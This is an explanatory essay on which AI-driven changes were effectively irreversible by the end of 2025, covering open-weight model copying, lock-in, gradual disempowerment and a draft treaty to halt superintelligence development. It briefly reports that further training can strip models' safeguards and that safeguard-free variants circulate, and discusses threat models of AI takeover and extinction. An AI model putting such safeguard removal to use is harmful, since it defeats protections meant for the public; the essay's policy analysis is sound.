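# Which AI-driven changes were already effectively irreversible by the end of 2025

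## What makes a change irreversible, and where AI stood at the end of 2025

A change is effectively irreversible when it could be reversed in principle but no government, company or plausible coalition could do so in practice. It is merely difficult to undo when identifiable people could reverse it by accepting a known kind of loss, such as money written off or slower work. The spread of artificial intelligence in the early 2020s brought changes that might fit either description, and public debate often confuses the two. People say "the genie is out of the bottle" about a file that anyone can copy, but also about a building full of processors that its owner could switch off.

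The main candidates for irreversible change are AI models that anyone can download, the published methods for building them, the data centers that run the models, the working habits that have formed around them, the skills people may lose by relying on them, and the written record that now includes their output. The cutoff is 31 December 2025, but later events still count as evidence. If somebody undid a change in 2026, it was not irreversible at the end of 2025. If a change lasted, that is weaker evidence that it was irreversible, because a year in which nobody tried to undo it shows very little.

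### Models, weights and access

Most of these changes stem from AI models. An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, a very long list of numbers inside it. The NTIA, the US government's agency for telecommunications policy, described models this way in a 2024 report on those with widely available weights. To train a model, a developer starts with weights that produce nonsense, runs enormous quantities of example text through the model, and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the output improves. Training the strongest models takes thousands of specialised processors and a great deal of money.

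Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is a much smaller job than training it. The model uses its weights to turn an input into an answer, and the weights don't change. Training, the expensive part, produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it again.

Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access through a website or an interface that other programs can call. Users of such a closed model see its answers but not its weights, and the company can monitor, alter or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then make a derivative model by training it further on new data, compressing it, or merging it with another model. The NTIA notes that these changes need far less computing power and expertise than training from scratch,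 and that the same techniques can remove a model's safeguards. The developer also can no longer monitor who uses the model or for what.

"Open" is used loosely to describe several kinds of release. A company may publish a model's weights but withhold the training data, give the weights only to vetted researchers, or attach a licence whose conditions are hard to enforce. Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a practice known as distillation.

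### Three things "irreversible" can mean

In the weakest sense, an event is irreversible if it cannot be made not to have happened. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in this sense because time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone. The publication of a model is irreversible in the same sense. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, add the opposite problem that, with unlimited time, energy and money, people could in principle undo the effects of any change, so nothing would be irreversible. Neither definition separates reversible changes from irreversible ones. Pols and Romijn therefore treat reversibility as a relation between a change and a particular party. Soil erosion can be irreversible for a farming village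 even if the soil will recover on a geological timescale or a richer country could restore it.

A more useful meaning is that nobody can restore the earlier state. Whether a change is irreversible in this sense depends largely on whether a substitute is acceptable. Pols and Romijn give the example of a guest who breaks the host's escargot tongs and buys a new pair. Most hosts would accept the new tongs because they work just as well. A community that has lost a sacred grove would not accept a newly planted one in the same way, because it valued that particular grove rather than its function. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility by function, as the ability to maintain and restore what a system does. That is the right standard for most of the AI-driven changes considered here. For example, an office that gives up its AI tools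 can reverse the change without rehiring its 2021 staff, as long as it can still get its letters out.

In the remaining sense, a change is irreversible if nobody can stop its future effects. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) sets two separate conditions for a technology to be reversible. People must be able to stop its further development and deployment, and they must be able to undo its undesirable results. Either condition can easily be met without the other. A government can close its nuclear power stations and still have the waste, while a coastal town may be able to clean its beach after every oil spill but have no power to stop the tankers.

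Economists use "irreversible" in a narrower sense that causes confusion in arguments about AI. They call an investment irreversible if it is a sunk cost, money that the investor cannot recover by stopping. Sunstein's examples include advertising, factory improvements and even office computers, which sell second-hand for much less than they cost. Manson (2007) separates this economic sense from a thermodynamic and a medical one. The distinction is worth keeping because, by the economists' standard, almost everything a company builds is irreversible once it is paid for, whether or not the company has to keep using it.

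Scientists often use the word "irreversible" just as loosely. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that made real use of these terms and found that about three quarters never defined them. They distinguish a categorical sense, as when a species dies out, from a relative one, in which a change cannot be undone on the timescale that people care about. "Effectively irreversible" is a relative term, and for AI the relevant timescale is the years, or at most the few decades, over which governments and companies plan.

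### A test in four questions

Four questions are enough to place most changes.

1. Is there a route back to the earlier state, or to something that does the same job? Taking away the cause may not suffice. A lake that fertiliser has turned murky can stay murky after the runoff falls to a level at which the water was once clear. Ecologists call this hysteresis: the threshold for going back differs from the threshold for setting out.
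2. How many parties must cooperate, and what happens if one of them refuses?
3. What would it cost, and how long would it take?
4. What would remain afterwards?

Three of these questions resemble the criteria Verbruggen's paper uses to assess reversibility: the duration of impacts, the cost of revoking them and the availability of substitutes. The question about parties follows from Pols and Romijn's point that a change is always reversible or irreversible *for somebody*. They describe a threshold at which a community can no longer reverse a change by itself, but a national government or an international body still can. With AI, even a large state often cannot reverse a change alone.

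The answers place each change in one of three grades. A change is readily undone if one party, or a few, can reverse it within an ordinary budget and with few lasting effects, as when a firm cancels a software subscription after a month's trial. It is costly to undo if there is a way to reverse it, the people who would have to act can be identified and have the power to do so, and the loss is of a known kind, however large. It is effectively irreversible if it could be reversed only in theory, because reversal needs the consent of people whom nobody can list or compel, or because it would cost more or take longer than any plausible coalition could bear. Verbruggen's similar scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, and reserves "irreversibility" for the absolute end.

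Deciding which changes are irreversible takes judgement, and the hardest cases depend on what counts as a "plausible" reversal. Suppose five governments could jointly reverse a change but none of them wants to. If predictable unwillingness counts as inability, this change is irreversible, and so are many others. It seems better to use a stricter reading and call a change irreversible only if there is no way to reverse it, because unwilling governments can change their minds after an election or a disaster, but willingness doesn't help when no way exists. The stricter reading has a limit, however, because a reversal that needs thousands of strangers to change their minds at the same moment is hardly plausible.

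How irreversible a harm is can also change over time. Pols and Romijn observe that a community that suffers a financial blow can afford fewer repairs afterwards, so a harm it could once have reversed becomes irreversible for it, even though the harm itself is no bigger. Any judgment that a change is irreversible therefore needs to state when and for whom.

### The test applied to leaded petrol

Leaded petrol shows how one technology can receive two grades. From 1922 refiners added a lead compound to petrol to improve engine performance, and by the 1970s almost all petrol worldwide contained it. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), a United Nations Environment Programme press release on how its use ended, provides most of the answers.

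The use of leaded petrol could be reversed because refineries could make petrol without lead and cars could run on it. People could keep driving, so the change was far easier to ask for than a ban on driving. The many parties that had to act did not need to do so together. A government that banned leaded petrol cleaned the air in its own cities whatever its neighbours did, and countries that still allowed it could not reintroduce it elsewhere.

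The phase-out of leaded petrol was still slow. When UNEP began its campaign in 2002, 117 countries used the fuel. The campaign had to pay for refinery upgrades and overcome resistance from oil dealers and lead producers. Sub-Saharan Africa finished in 2006, and Algeria, the last country, stopped in July 2021. The Independent's *UN hails end of poisonous leaded gas use in cars worldwide* (2021) made clear that this "official end" applied only to cars.

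The lead remained after sales of the fuel ended. According to UNEP, the fuel had polluted air, soil, drinking water and food crops for most of a century. Lead is an element and does not break down, so ending sales removed none of it from the ground. A city can replace the soil in one playground, but no one can replace it along every old road in the world. The harm to people who grew up exposed to lead cannot be undone either. UNEP, citing some studies, puts their loss at 5 to 10 IQ points. Rob De Jong, who heads UNEP's work on sustainable mobility, spoke of the world dealing with the consequences for a century.

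Ending the sale of leaded petrol was thus costly, but many governments did it. The spread of lead through the world's soil, however, was effectively irreversible. It would therefore have been wrong to call leaded petrol as a whole either reversible or irreversible, and a single verdict on AI could be wrong for the same reason.

### Why the difference matters to a decision

A bad decision does less harm if it is easy to reverse, because an irreversible one also removes the chance to decide better later. The economists Arrow and Fisher developed this idea into an argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Arrow and Fisher imagined authorities choosing whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, before anyone knew what the forest would be worth. They concluded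 that the options an irreversible choice destroys should be counted against it as well. Environmental economists call the corresponding benefit of waiting quasi-option value, and writers on investment use "option value" for a closely related idea.

An example shows where the charge comes from. It follows the two-period model in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, but uses simpler, invented numbers. Clearing a forest for crops yields 50 now and 50 later. Keeping it yields 30 now. Later the standing forest will be worth either 110 or 10, with equal chances, and the owner will learn which before deciding whether to clear it then. The example ignores interest.

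| Plan | Total if the forest proves valuable | Total if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep for good | 140 | 40 | 90 |
| Keep now, decide later | 140 | 80 | 110 |

An owner who compares only the first two plans will clear the forest, since that is worth 100 and keeping it is worth 90. The third plan, waiting, is worth more than either, with an expected value of 110. If the forest proves valuable, the owner keeps it and collects 30 + 110; if not, the owner clears it one period late and collects 30 + 50. In the OECD's terms, the quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting and that of the better immediate commitment, here 110 − 100 = 10.

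The charge depends on how hard the clearing is to undo. Suppose the owner can regrow the forest at the start of the later period for a price *c*. Clearing now then brings 50, followed by 110 − *c* if the forest proves valuable and 50 if it does not, an average total of 130 − *c*/2. At a price of 20 the average is 120, and the owner should clear now and regrow the forest if it proves valuable. At 40, clearing and waiting are equally good. Between 40 and 60, an owner who has cleared a valuable forest will still pay to regrow it, but will wish he had waited. Above 60, regrowing costs more than it brings, so he doesn't do it, and the average is 100, the same as if regrowth were impossible. That threshold would be different for a richer owner or one who values forests differently.

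This argument for waiting holds only if the owner will know more later. Otherwise, leaving the forest standing to decide later is worth 90 at best, and clearing is again the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that the 1974 argument assumed "independent learning", in which the information arrives in time whether or not anyone develops the land. AI does not always fit that assumption well. The NTIA warned that evidence of a model's risks might arise only after its release, in which case a developer who waits may learn little. Staged release partly addresses this, because a company can give a model to a limited group, or offer it as a closed service, and learn from its use before releasing the weights.

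Sunstein stresses that both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses, because precautions use up money that can't be recovered and people never get postponed benefits at the time they could have had them. The extra weight that irreversibility adds may also be modest. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which it mattered considerably less than the ordinary work of estimating the forests' value. The argument therefore justifies giving extra weight to keeping options open, but it doesn't justify automatically rejecting every irreversible change.

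Grading a change as irreversible when it is only hard to reverse leads people to stop looking for a way to undo it. The opposite mistake leads them to rely on a repair that nobody will be able to carry out.

### The candidates on 31 December 2025

By the end of 2025, developers had published the weights of capable models, and users around the world held copies. Papers and public code explained the main methods for building such models, although the leading companies kept many details of their newest models secret. Companies had put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers, some running and others still under construction. Many people and firms had reorganized part of their work around AI tools. Researchers had early signs that people who rely on such tools can get worse at working without them, but lacked the long-term data to judge how long the loss would last. AI-generated text,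 much of it unlabeled, had mixed with human writing across the open web.

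## The case that some changes are already permanent

People who think AI has already changed the world permanently usually rely on one of two arguments. The first is that once the public has copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The second is that firms and governments that come to depend on AI gradually lose the ability to stop using it. The two arguments often appear together, but either could be right without the other. Copied models could be widespread but hardly used, or the world could depend heavily on closed models that three companies kept on their own servers.

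### The copying argument

The argument about files is short enough to set out in full.

1. Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original.
2. Nobody has a list of the people who hold copies.
3. One surviving copy is enough to put the model back into circulation.
4. So once the public has downloaded a model, no developer or government can restore the state in which only the developer had it.

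The NTIA accepts most of this. Its 2024 report states that developers cannot withdraw access to weights once they have published them. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can take down a page, but users who already have the file can still share it elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They don't expect licences to help much either. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, but someone allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

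Recalling a model would be difficult because every holder would have to delete it. Suppose a government orders this and each holder independently has a 99 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is about 37 percent with 100 holders and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 holders, and a popular model has far more holders than that. In practice, their decisions would not be independent, since a frightening law would push many of them to comply at once. But the people most likely to keep their copies include those the government most wants to stop from using the model.

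Deleting a model file takes seconds and costs nothing, but too many parties hold copies for a recall to work. A country that somehow cleared every copy from its territory would, unlike one that banned leaded petrol, still face people abroad who could use the model against it or send it back. Derivative models are even harder to find, because their weights differ from the original's and a search for exact copies would miss them. In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the Centre for Future Generations states that thousands of variants without their safeguards already circulate.

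The copying argument does not apply to every release. In a comment that the NTIA quotes, the software platform GitHub pointed out that most things people post online stay obscure. If a dozen people have downloaded a model and the developer knows who they are, a recall might work. The NTIA also notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where legal takedown requests have more effect. However, that limits only the use of a model, and the copying argument is that people would still possess it.

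The argument therefore establishes permanence by the end of 2025 only if people had copied capable models widely before then, and there is good evidence that they had. By July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, and five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Early that year the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of a model comparable to a closed one that OpenAI announced at about the same time. Open models were not far behind the best closed ones; the research group Epoch AI had estimated in 2024 that they trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

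This permanence covers only the models that were already out, and developers could still decide to keep the next ones closed. The NTIA accounts for this in its method for judging risk. Because it is difficult to "un-release" weights, it holds that restrictions work best on models that have not yet been widely released, and that a regulator should ask how much danger a new model would add to that posed by the models already available. Permanent possession of the weights also does not imply permanent harm. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, though they warn against treating that as evidence of safety.

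### Opposite policies from the same premise

In July 2026 the American AI industry argued publicly about open weights, but both sides agreed that weights cannot be taken back once released. The argument was prompted by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American ones. An open letter dated 24 July, published by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged policymakers not to restrict open models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led the effort, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Anthropic was then the only leading developer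 that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The signatories concede the main premise of the copying argument. They write that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control," and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they conclude that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights." They reason that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and repair weaknesses. They also think that closed models concentrate risk in a few companies, whose systems can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing.

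Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He too writes that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", and gives this as one reason open models may carry more risk than closed ones. He denies ever wanting a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asks for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He would use the results to decide whether a particular open model is too dangerous, which amounts to restraint in releasing the most powerful ones.

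Amodei also cites the difficulty of control as a reason to oppose restrictions that some officials were considering. He argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His own proposal, testing, has a similar weakness. He admits that it would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part.

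Özcan and colleagues had already proposed something between these positions in 2025. They would keep most models open, but offer those above a set danger threshold only to vetted researchers or in environments where users never receive the weights. They say developers would not need to withdraw existing models, many of which may count as low-risk.

The signatories think defenders gain more than attackers from a capability that everyone has, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while preparing a defence takes years even in the best case. If he is right, there is much to gain from waiting and keeping the choice open, because a release gives attackers something that nobody can take back. If the signatories are right, waiting also does irreversible harm, and permanence is even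 an advantage. They promise businesses freedom from dependence on a single supplier, and that promise would be worth much less if the supplier could recall the model.

Both sides had commercial interests in the outcome. But the signatories conceded that developers lose control of released weights, even though their case would have been easier to make if the weights could be recalled. Their agreement with Amodei on this point is therefore better evidence than either side's policy.

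### The dependence argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the more ambitious argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need people. People control institutions explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because a company cannot operate without staff and a government cannot operate without taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An employer who treats workers badly enough will lose them, even if no law protects them.

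AI could weaken this influence step by step. A firm that replaces some of its staff because AI does the work better or more cheaply has less reason to care what those people want. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on taxing wages, so it has less need for citizens who are healthy, educated and willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, countries that live off oil or a similar resource, whose rulers can ignore citizens because they don't need their taxes. The losses also spread from one area to another. Owners of AI companies can turn wealth into political influence, and machines increasingly drive changes in culture, which alter how people vote and spend.

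Competition keeps the process going even if many participants dislike it. A company that keeps its staff out of loyalty has higher costs than its rivals and may lose customers to them. A state that holds back may fall behind its neighbours in wealth and military strength. Each actor would therefore lose by withdrawing alone, and competitors tend to displace those who resist.

This claim is stronger than saying that people would find AI hard to give up. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and tax revolts work because governments need the money. If AI removes both needs, people lose the tools they would have used to reverse the change, much as Pols and Romijn's impoverished community lost the means to pay for repairs. Kulveit and colleagues describe the end state as an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

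Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that in this account each loss of influence leads to another and nothing pushes back. He thinks this leaves out much of what societies do when a technology threatens them, as people interpret what is happening, form movements, and fight over it. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

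Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that AI also makes it harder for people to organise. But this applies to a late stage of the process. At the end of 2025 governments still needed taxpayers and employers still needed staff, so people still had the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. Jedlička shows only that an account without resistance is incomplete, not that resistance would succeed, but that is a serious gap when the question is what was already permanent by 2025.

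A second gap in the dependence argument is that actors who would each lose by withdrawing alone may still be able to withdraw together. A refiner that removed lead from petrol while its rivals did not would have paid for the change alone, but a national ban spread the cost across all refiners. The dependence argument therefore holds only if such joint action has become impossible, among states as well as firms.

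### How early adoption can fix an outcome

Economists have a more precise account of how people can get stuck with a technology, and it does not require anyone to lose political power. It applies where there are increasing returns, meaning that each person who adopts a technology makes it more attractive to the next. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses this idea to explain why the standard keyboard layout survived. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. Retraining typists was also expensive. Other economists later disputed whether QWERTY was worse than its rivals, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that example.

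In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. Something as trivial as a dog running into the road may then put one side far enough ahead that everyone joins it. After that, paying a few drivers to change sides would be useless. Arthur's later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), likewise concludes that an ordinary tax or subsidy may not be enough to undo lock-in.

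Invented numbers make his model easy to follow. Suppose offices replace their outdated telephone desks one at a time, each choosing between an AI service and a shared call centre staffed by people. Half the offices prefer AI and half prefer people, and they choose in random order. Both services improve with experience, so each customer a service gains adds one point to its value for later customers.

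| | AI service | Staffed call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Office that prefers AI | 10 + earlier AI customers | 8 + earlier call-centre customers |
| Office that prefers people | 4 + earlier AI customers | 10 + earlier call-centre customers |

At the start, the call centre is worth 9 to the average office and the AI service 7. While neither service is far ahead, each office follows its own preference, so the AI service's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each choice. Once that lead reaches seven, even an office that prefers people does better with AI, and every later office chooses it. Once the call centre leads by three, even an office that prefers AI chooses the call centre. One of these must happen eventually. Because the AI service has to get seven ahead before it falls three behind, it wins 3 times in 10, although it was the worse choice on average.

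Suppose the AI service wins when it has twelve customers and the call centre has five. The next office that prefers people values AI at 16 and the call centre at 15, so a two-point subsidy for the call centre would still change its choice. After the AI service gains another hundred customers, the values are 116 and 15, and the subsidy would have to exceed 101. A government that waits to see which service wins may therefore need a far larger subsidy to reverse the outcome.

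The same example shows the difference between permanence and the risk of it. When the AI service leads by six customers, it has a 90 percent chance of winning, but a short run of offices that prefer people could still reverse the trend. With twelve customers against six, its market share is 67 percent. With twelve against five, the outcome is fixed, and its share is 71 percent. An observer who knew only the market shares, and not what each office would gain by choosing differently, could not tell which outcome was fixed. Figures on the rapid adoption of AI likewise cannot show whether the change is already permanent.

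Arthur's model also shows less about leaving a technology than the word "lock-in" suggests. He assumes that each adopter chooses once and keeps that choice, so the model explains why newcomers follow the crowd but offers little evidence on whether existing users can go back. It describes new technologies competing to replace an outmoded one, which is not quite the same as the choice between AI and established ways of working. And it includes no government that can move everyone at once, as Sweden's did in 1967 when it switched all traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night. That change took years of preparation and a great deal of money, so driving on the left was costly to undo but not effectively irreversible.

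Once Swedish drivers had switched sides of the road, none of them had a reason to switch back, because each driver is better off on the same side as everyone else. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be harder to escape. If all firms in an industry, or all major states, agreed to rely less on AI, each could still gain by secretly breaking the agreement. Somebody would have to monitor compliance and punish cheating for as long as that temptation lasted.

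Anyone arguing that dependence on AI was already permanent by 31 December 2025 would need evidence that institutions had become less responsive to people because they needed people less, and that even a coalition of governments could no longer slow or reverse the process. Evidence that workers had started to lose skills would help only if the loss also prevented such a coalition from acting. Kulveit and colleagues, writing in January 2025, do not claim to have shown that dependence was already permanent. They described a process that lay mostly ahead and thought intervention was still possible.

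## The case that nearly everything can still be undone at a price

Two groups of writers go further than Kulveit and colleagues and treat almost nothing about AI as irreversible, though they agree on little else. The first group fears that a future AI system could kill everyone, and holds that governments can still stop its development. The second expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and its account implies that firms could still stop using most of the AI they had adopted. The second group also thinks that the drastic measures the first group wants would make matters worse.

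### Technologies that people turned down

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people delayed or declined out of caution. The list counters the common assumption that somebody will build any feasible and valuable technology, whatever anyone else decides. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists organised a moratorium on early recombinant DNA research and then accepted lasting limits on it. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering all advanced more slowly than they could have.

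Human cloning is Grace's most useful example, because countries held back without needing a treaty. Countries with quite different cultures barely pursued cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though she thinks either would have made them more competitive. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. She adds that valuable inventions can sit idle even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. She infers that economic forces drive technology less strongly than people suppose.

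These cases mostly show that people can refuse or delay a technology, which is a narrower conclusion than that they can undo one. A country that never cloned anyone has nothing to undo. Nuclear power comes closest to a reversal, since some governments closed working stations, but most of the list concerns things that people never started or did late. Restraint can also be temporary, as with the strep A ban, which ended after about thirty years. Grace expects any delay to AI to be finite and allows that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years. Her argument is about what people could still refuse after 2025, and it leaves open whether they could get rid of what they already had.

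### When racing stops paying

Grace also questions whether competitors always gain by breaking an agreement to hold back. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player loses one unit by building, and one who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if the AI is uncontrollable, both players lose ten units and neither takes anything. If neither builds, both score zero.

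| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | You build, rival waits | Both build | You wait, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50 percent | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| Certain | −11 | −11 | −10 |

Whatever the rival does, building is the better choice if there is no danger, as in an ordinary arms race, and the worse choice if disaster is certain. If the chance of disaster is 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other. An agreement to wait would then largely enforce itself, because neither player gains by building while the other waits.

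With the same numbers, if the chance of disaster is *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which falls below zero once *p* passes 45 percent. Few governments seem likely to think the risk is that high, but the threshold depends heavily on how bad the disaster is. If the loss is 100 units instead of 10, the threshold drops to about 8 percent. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and that human extinction is far more than ten times as bad as the cost of research.

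Whether a halt would need constant policing therefore depends partly on how dangerous the players believe AI is. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent will go on building, and its rival may then do better to build as well. The argument also applies only to AI that its builders have reason to fear. An insurer that uses a chatbot to answer letters risks no such disaster, but it still faces the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

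### What a halt would stop, and what it would leave

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) with anything like present techniques would lead to human extinction. In an earlier passage that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky doubted that refusing to build it would work, because chips are everywhere and people keep publishing better algorithms. He wrote that restraint by the leading actors only delays the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide.

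In November 2025 the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of this danger, published a draft treaty meant to stop both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with three sets of controls.

The first set limits training. The draft bans new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetic steps by a chip). DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, used about four times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no approval. Developers may train existing models further, but only up to 10²³ operations.

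A limit on training is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so governments must find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days. The chips are then monitored with inspectors, cameras and power measurements to check that they are not used to train forbidden models. If the checks are inadequate, the chips must stay off. Sixteen H100s could reach the 10²² mark in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster below the size limit is of little use for a banned run.

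The third set of controls covers research, because that last calculation goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, work that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 10²², which the small cluster could do in a week. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Nobody may fund, teach or publish the banned research, and officials would interview researchers and track where they work.

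The draft is severe, but it would leave most of the changes of the early 2020s in place. Companies could keep running their existing models for customers, large data centers would stay where they are under private ownership, and factories would keep making chips. Medical AI and other specialised applications could continue to develop. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained above the new limit by mid-2025. Many of these have published weights, and the draft concedes that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". So even people who expect the next models to kill everyone accept the copying argument for models that have already been released.

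In Bergen's terms, the treaty would stop further development without undoing the results so far. That may be enough if existing models are harmless. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously do much to speed the arrival of superintelligence. They write that once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control use as well as training, with more intrusive inspections. A halt therefore becomes more burdensome with each stronger release, and a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model could make it impossible.

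Scher and colleagues believe that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that the political will to do so does not exist. They repeated both judgments in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026. The first judgment matters more because unwilling governments may change their minds. If it is right, the continued growth of AI's abilities was still a choice at the end of 2025.

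### Adoption slow enough to leave

The second argument does not depend on a treaty. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society about as fast as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean unimportant.

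Their reasoning depends on the time between an invention and its effects. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages. Researchers find a method, such as the large language model; a company turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor; individuals try the product; and finally, people and organisations adapt how they live and work to it. Each stage has its own speed limit. A model that does well on tests may still make a poor product, and a firm with a good product may still need new procedures or regulatory approval before it gains much.

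Narayanan and Kapoor write about how fast AI is adopted, but their account also bears on whether adoption can be reversed. If most organisations were still only trying out products at the end of 2025, they had not yet rebuilt themselves around AI, and many could have stopped using it by cancelling a subscription. Many people had used generative AI by then, but for only a small share of their working hours.

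Slow adoption can still become hard to reverse, however. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their machines and retrain their workers. Going back to steam would then have meant rearranging everything again. The reorganisation that delays a technology's benefits also makes the technology harder to abandon. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence that changes were still reversible in 2025, but this evidence gets weaker each year that organisations adapt. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes that adoption is slow and expects advanced AI to spread quickly once it exists. If that is correct, there would be less time to reverse course, but it would not show that it was already too late by the end of 2025.

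Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the spread of model copies is permanent. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) they write that the core techniques are well known, that rival states can match the best models within months, and that capable models will inevitably become widely available. They favour resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. When worms began to spread across the internet, the defence came from better browsers and operating systems, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without taking away anyone's computer. Against biological attack they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also prefers resilience and thinks that a serious attempt to stop the spread would fail and damage freedom.

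Resilience strengthens the case for reversibility. A hospital that repairs its software is as safe from a particular attack as it was before the attacking model existed, even though the model is still in circulation. By Verbruggen's functional standard, the hospital has reversed the change that mattered to it. It is doubtful that this works everywhere. Scher and colleagues expect some attacks to remain much cheaper than any defence, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that governments have done little about it.

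### Does "it has been done before" carry over?

Grace's precedents are cases of declining a technology, but Scher and colleagues cite some true reversals. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. States have also verifiably destroyed most of the 97 chemical weapons factories they declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

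A few governments controlled those ships and warheads, and each could check on the others. A navy could also manage with fewer battleships as long as its rivals had fewer too. Governments agreed to limit less where activity was harder to see. The 1963 test ban left underground nuclear explosions legal because other countries could not reliably detect them.

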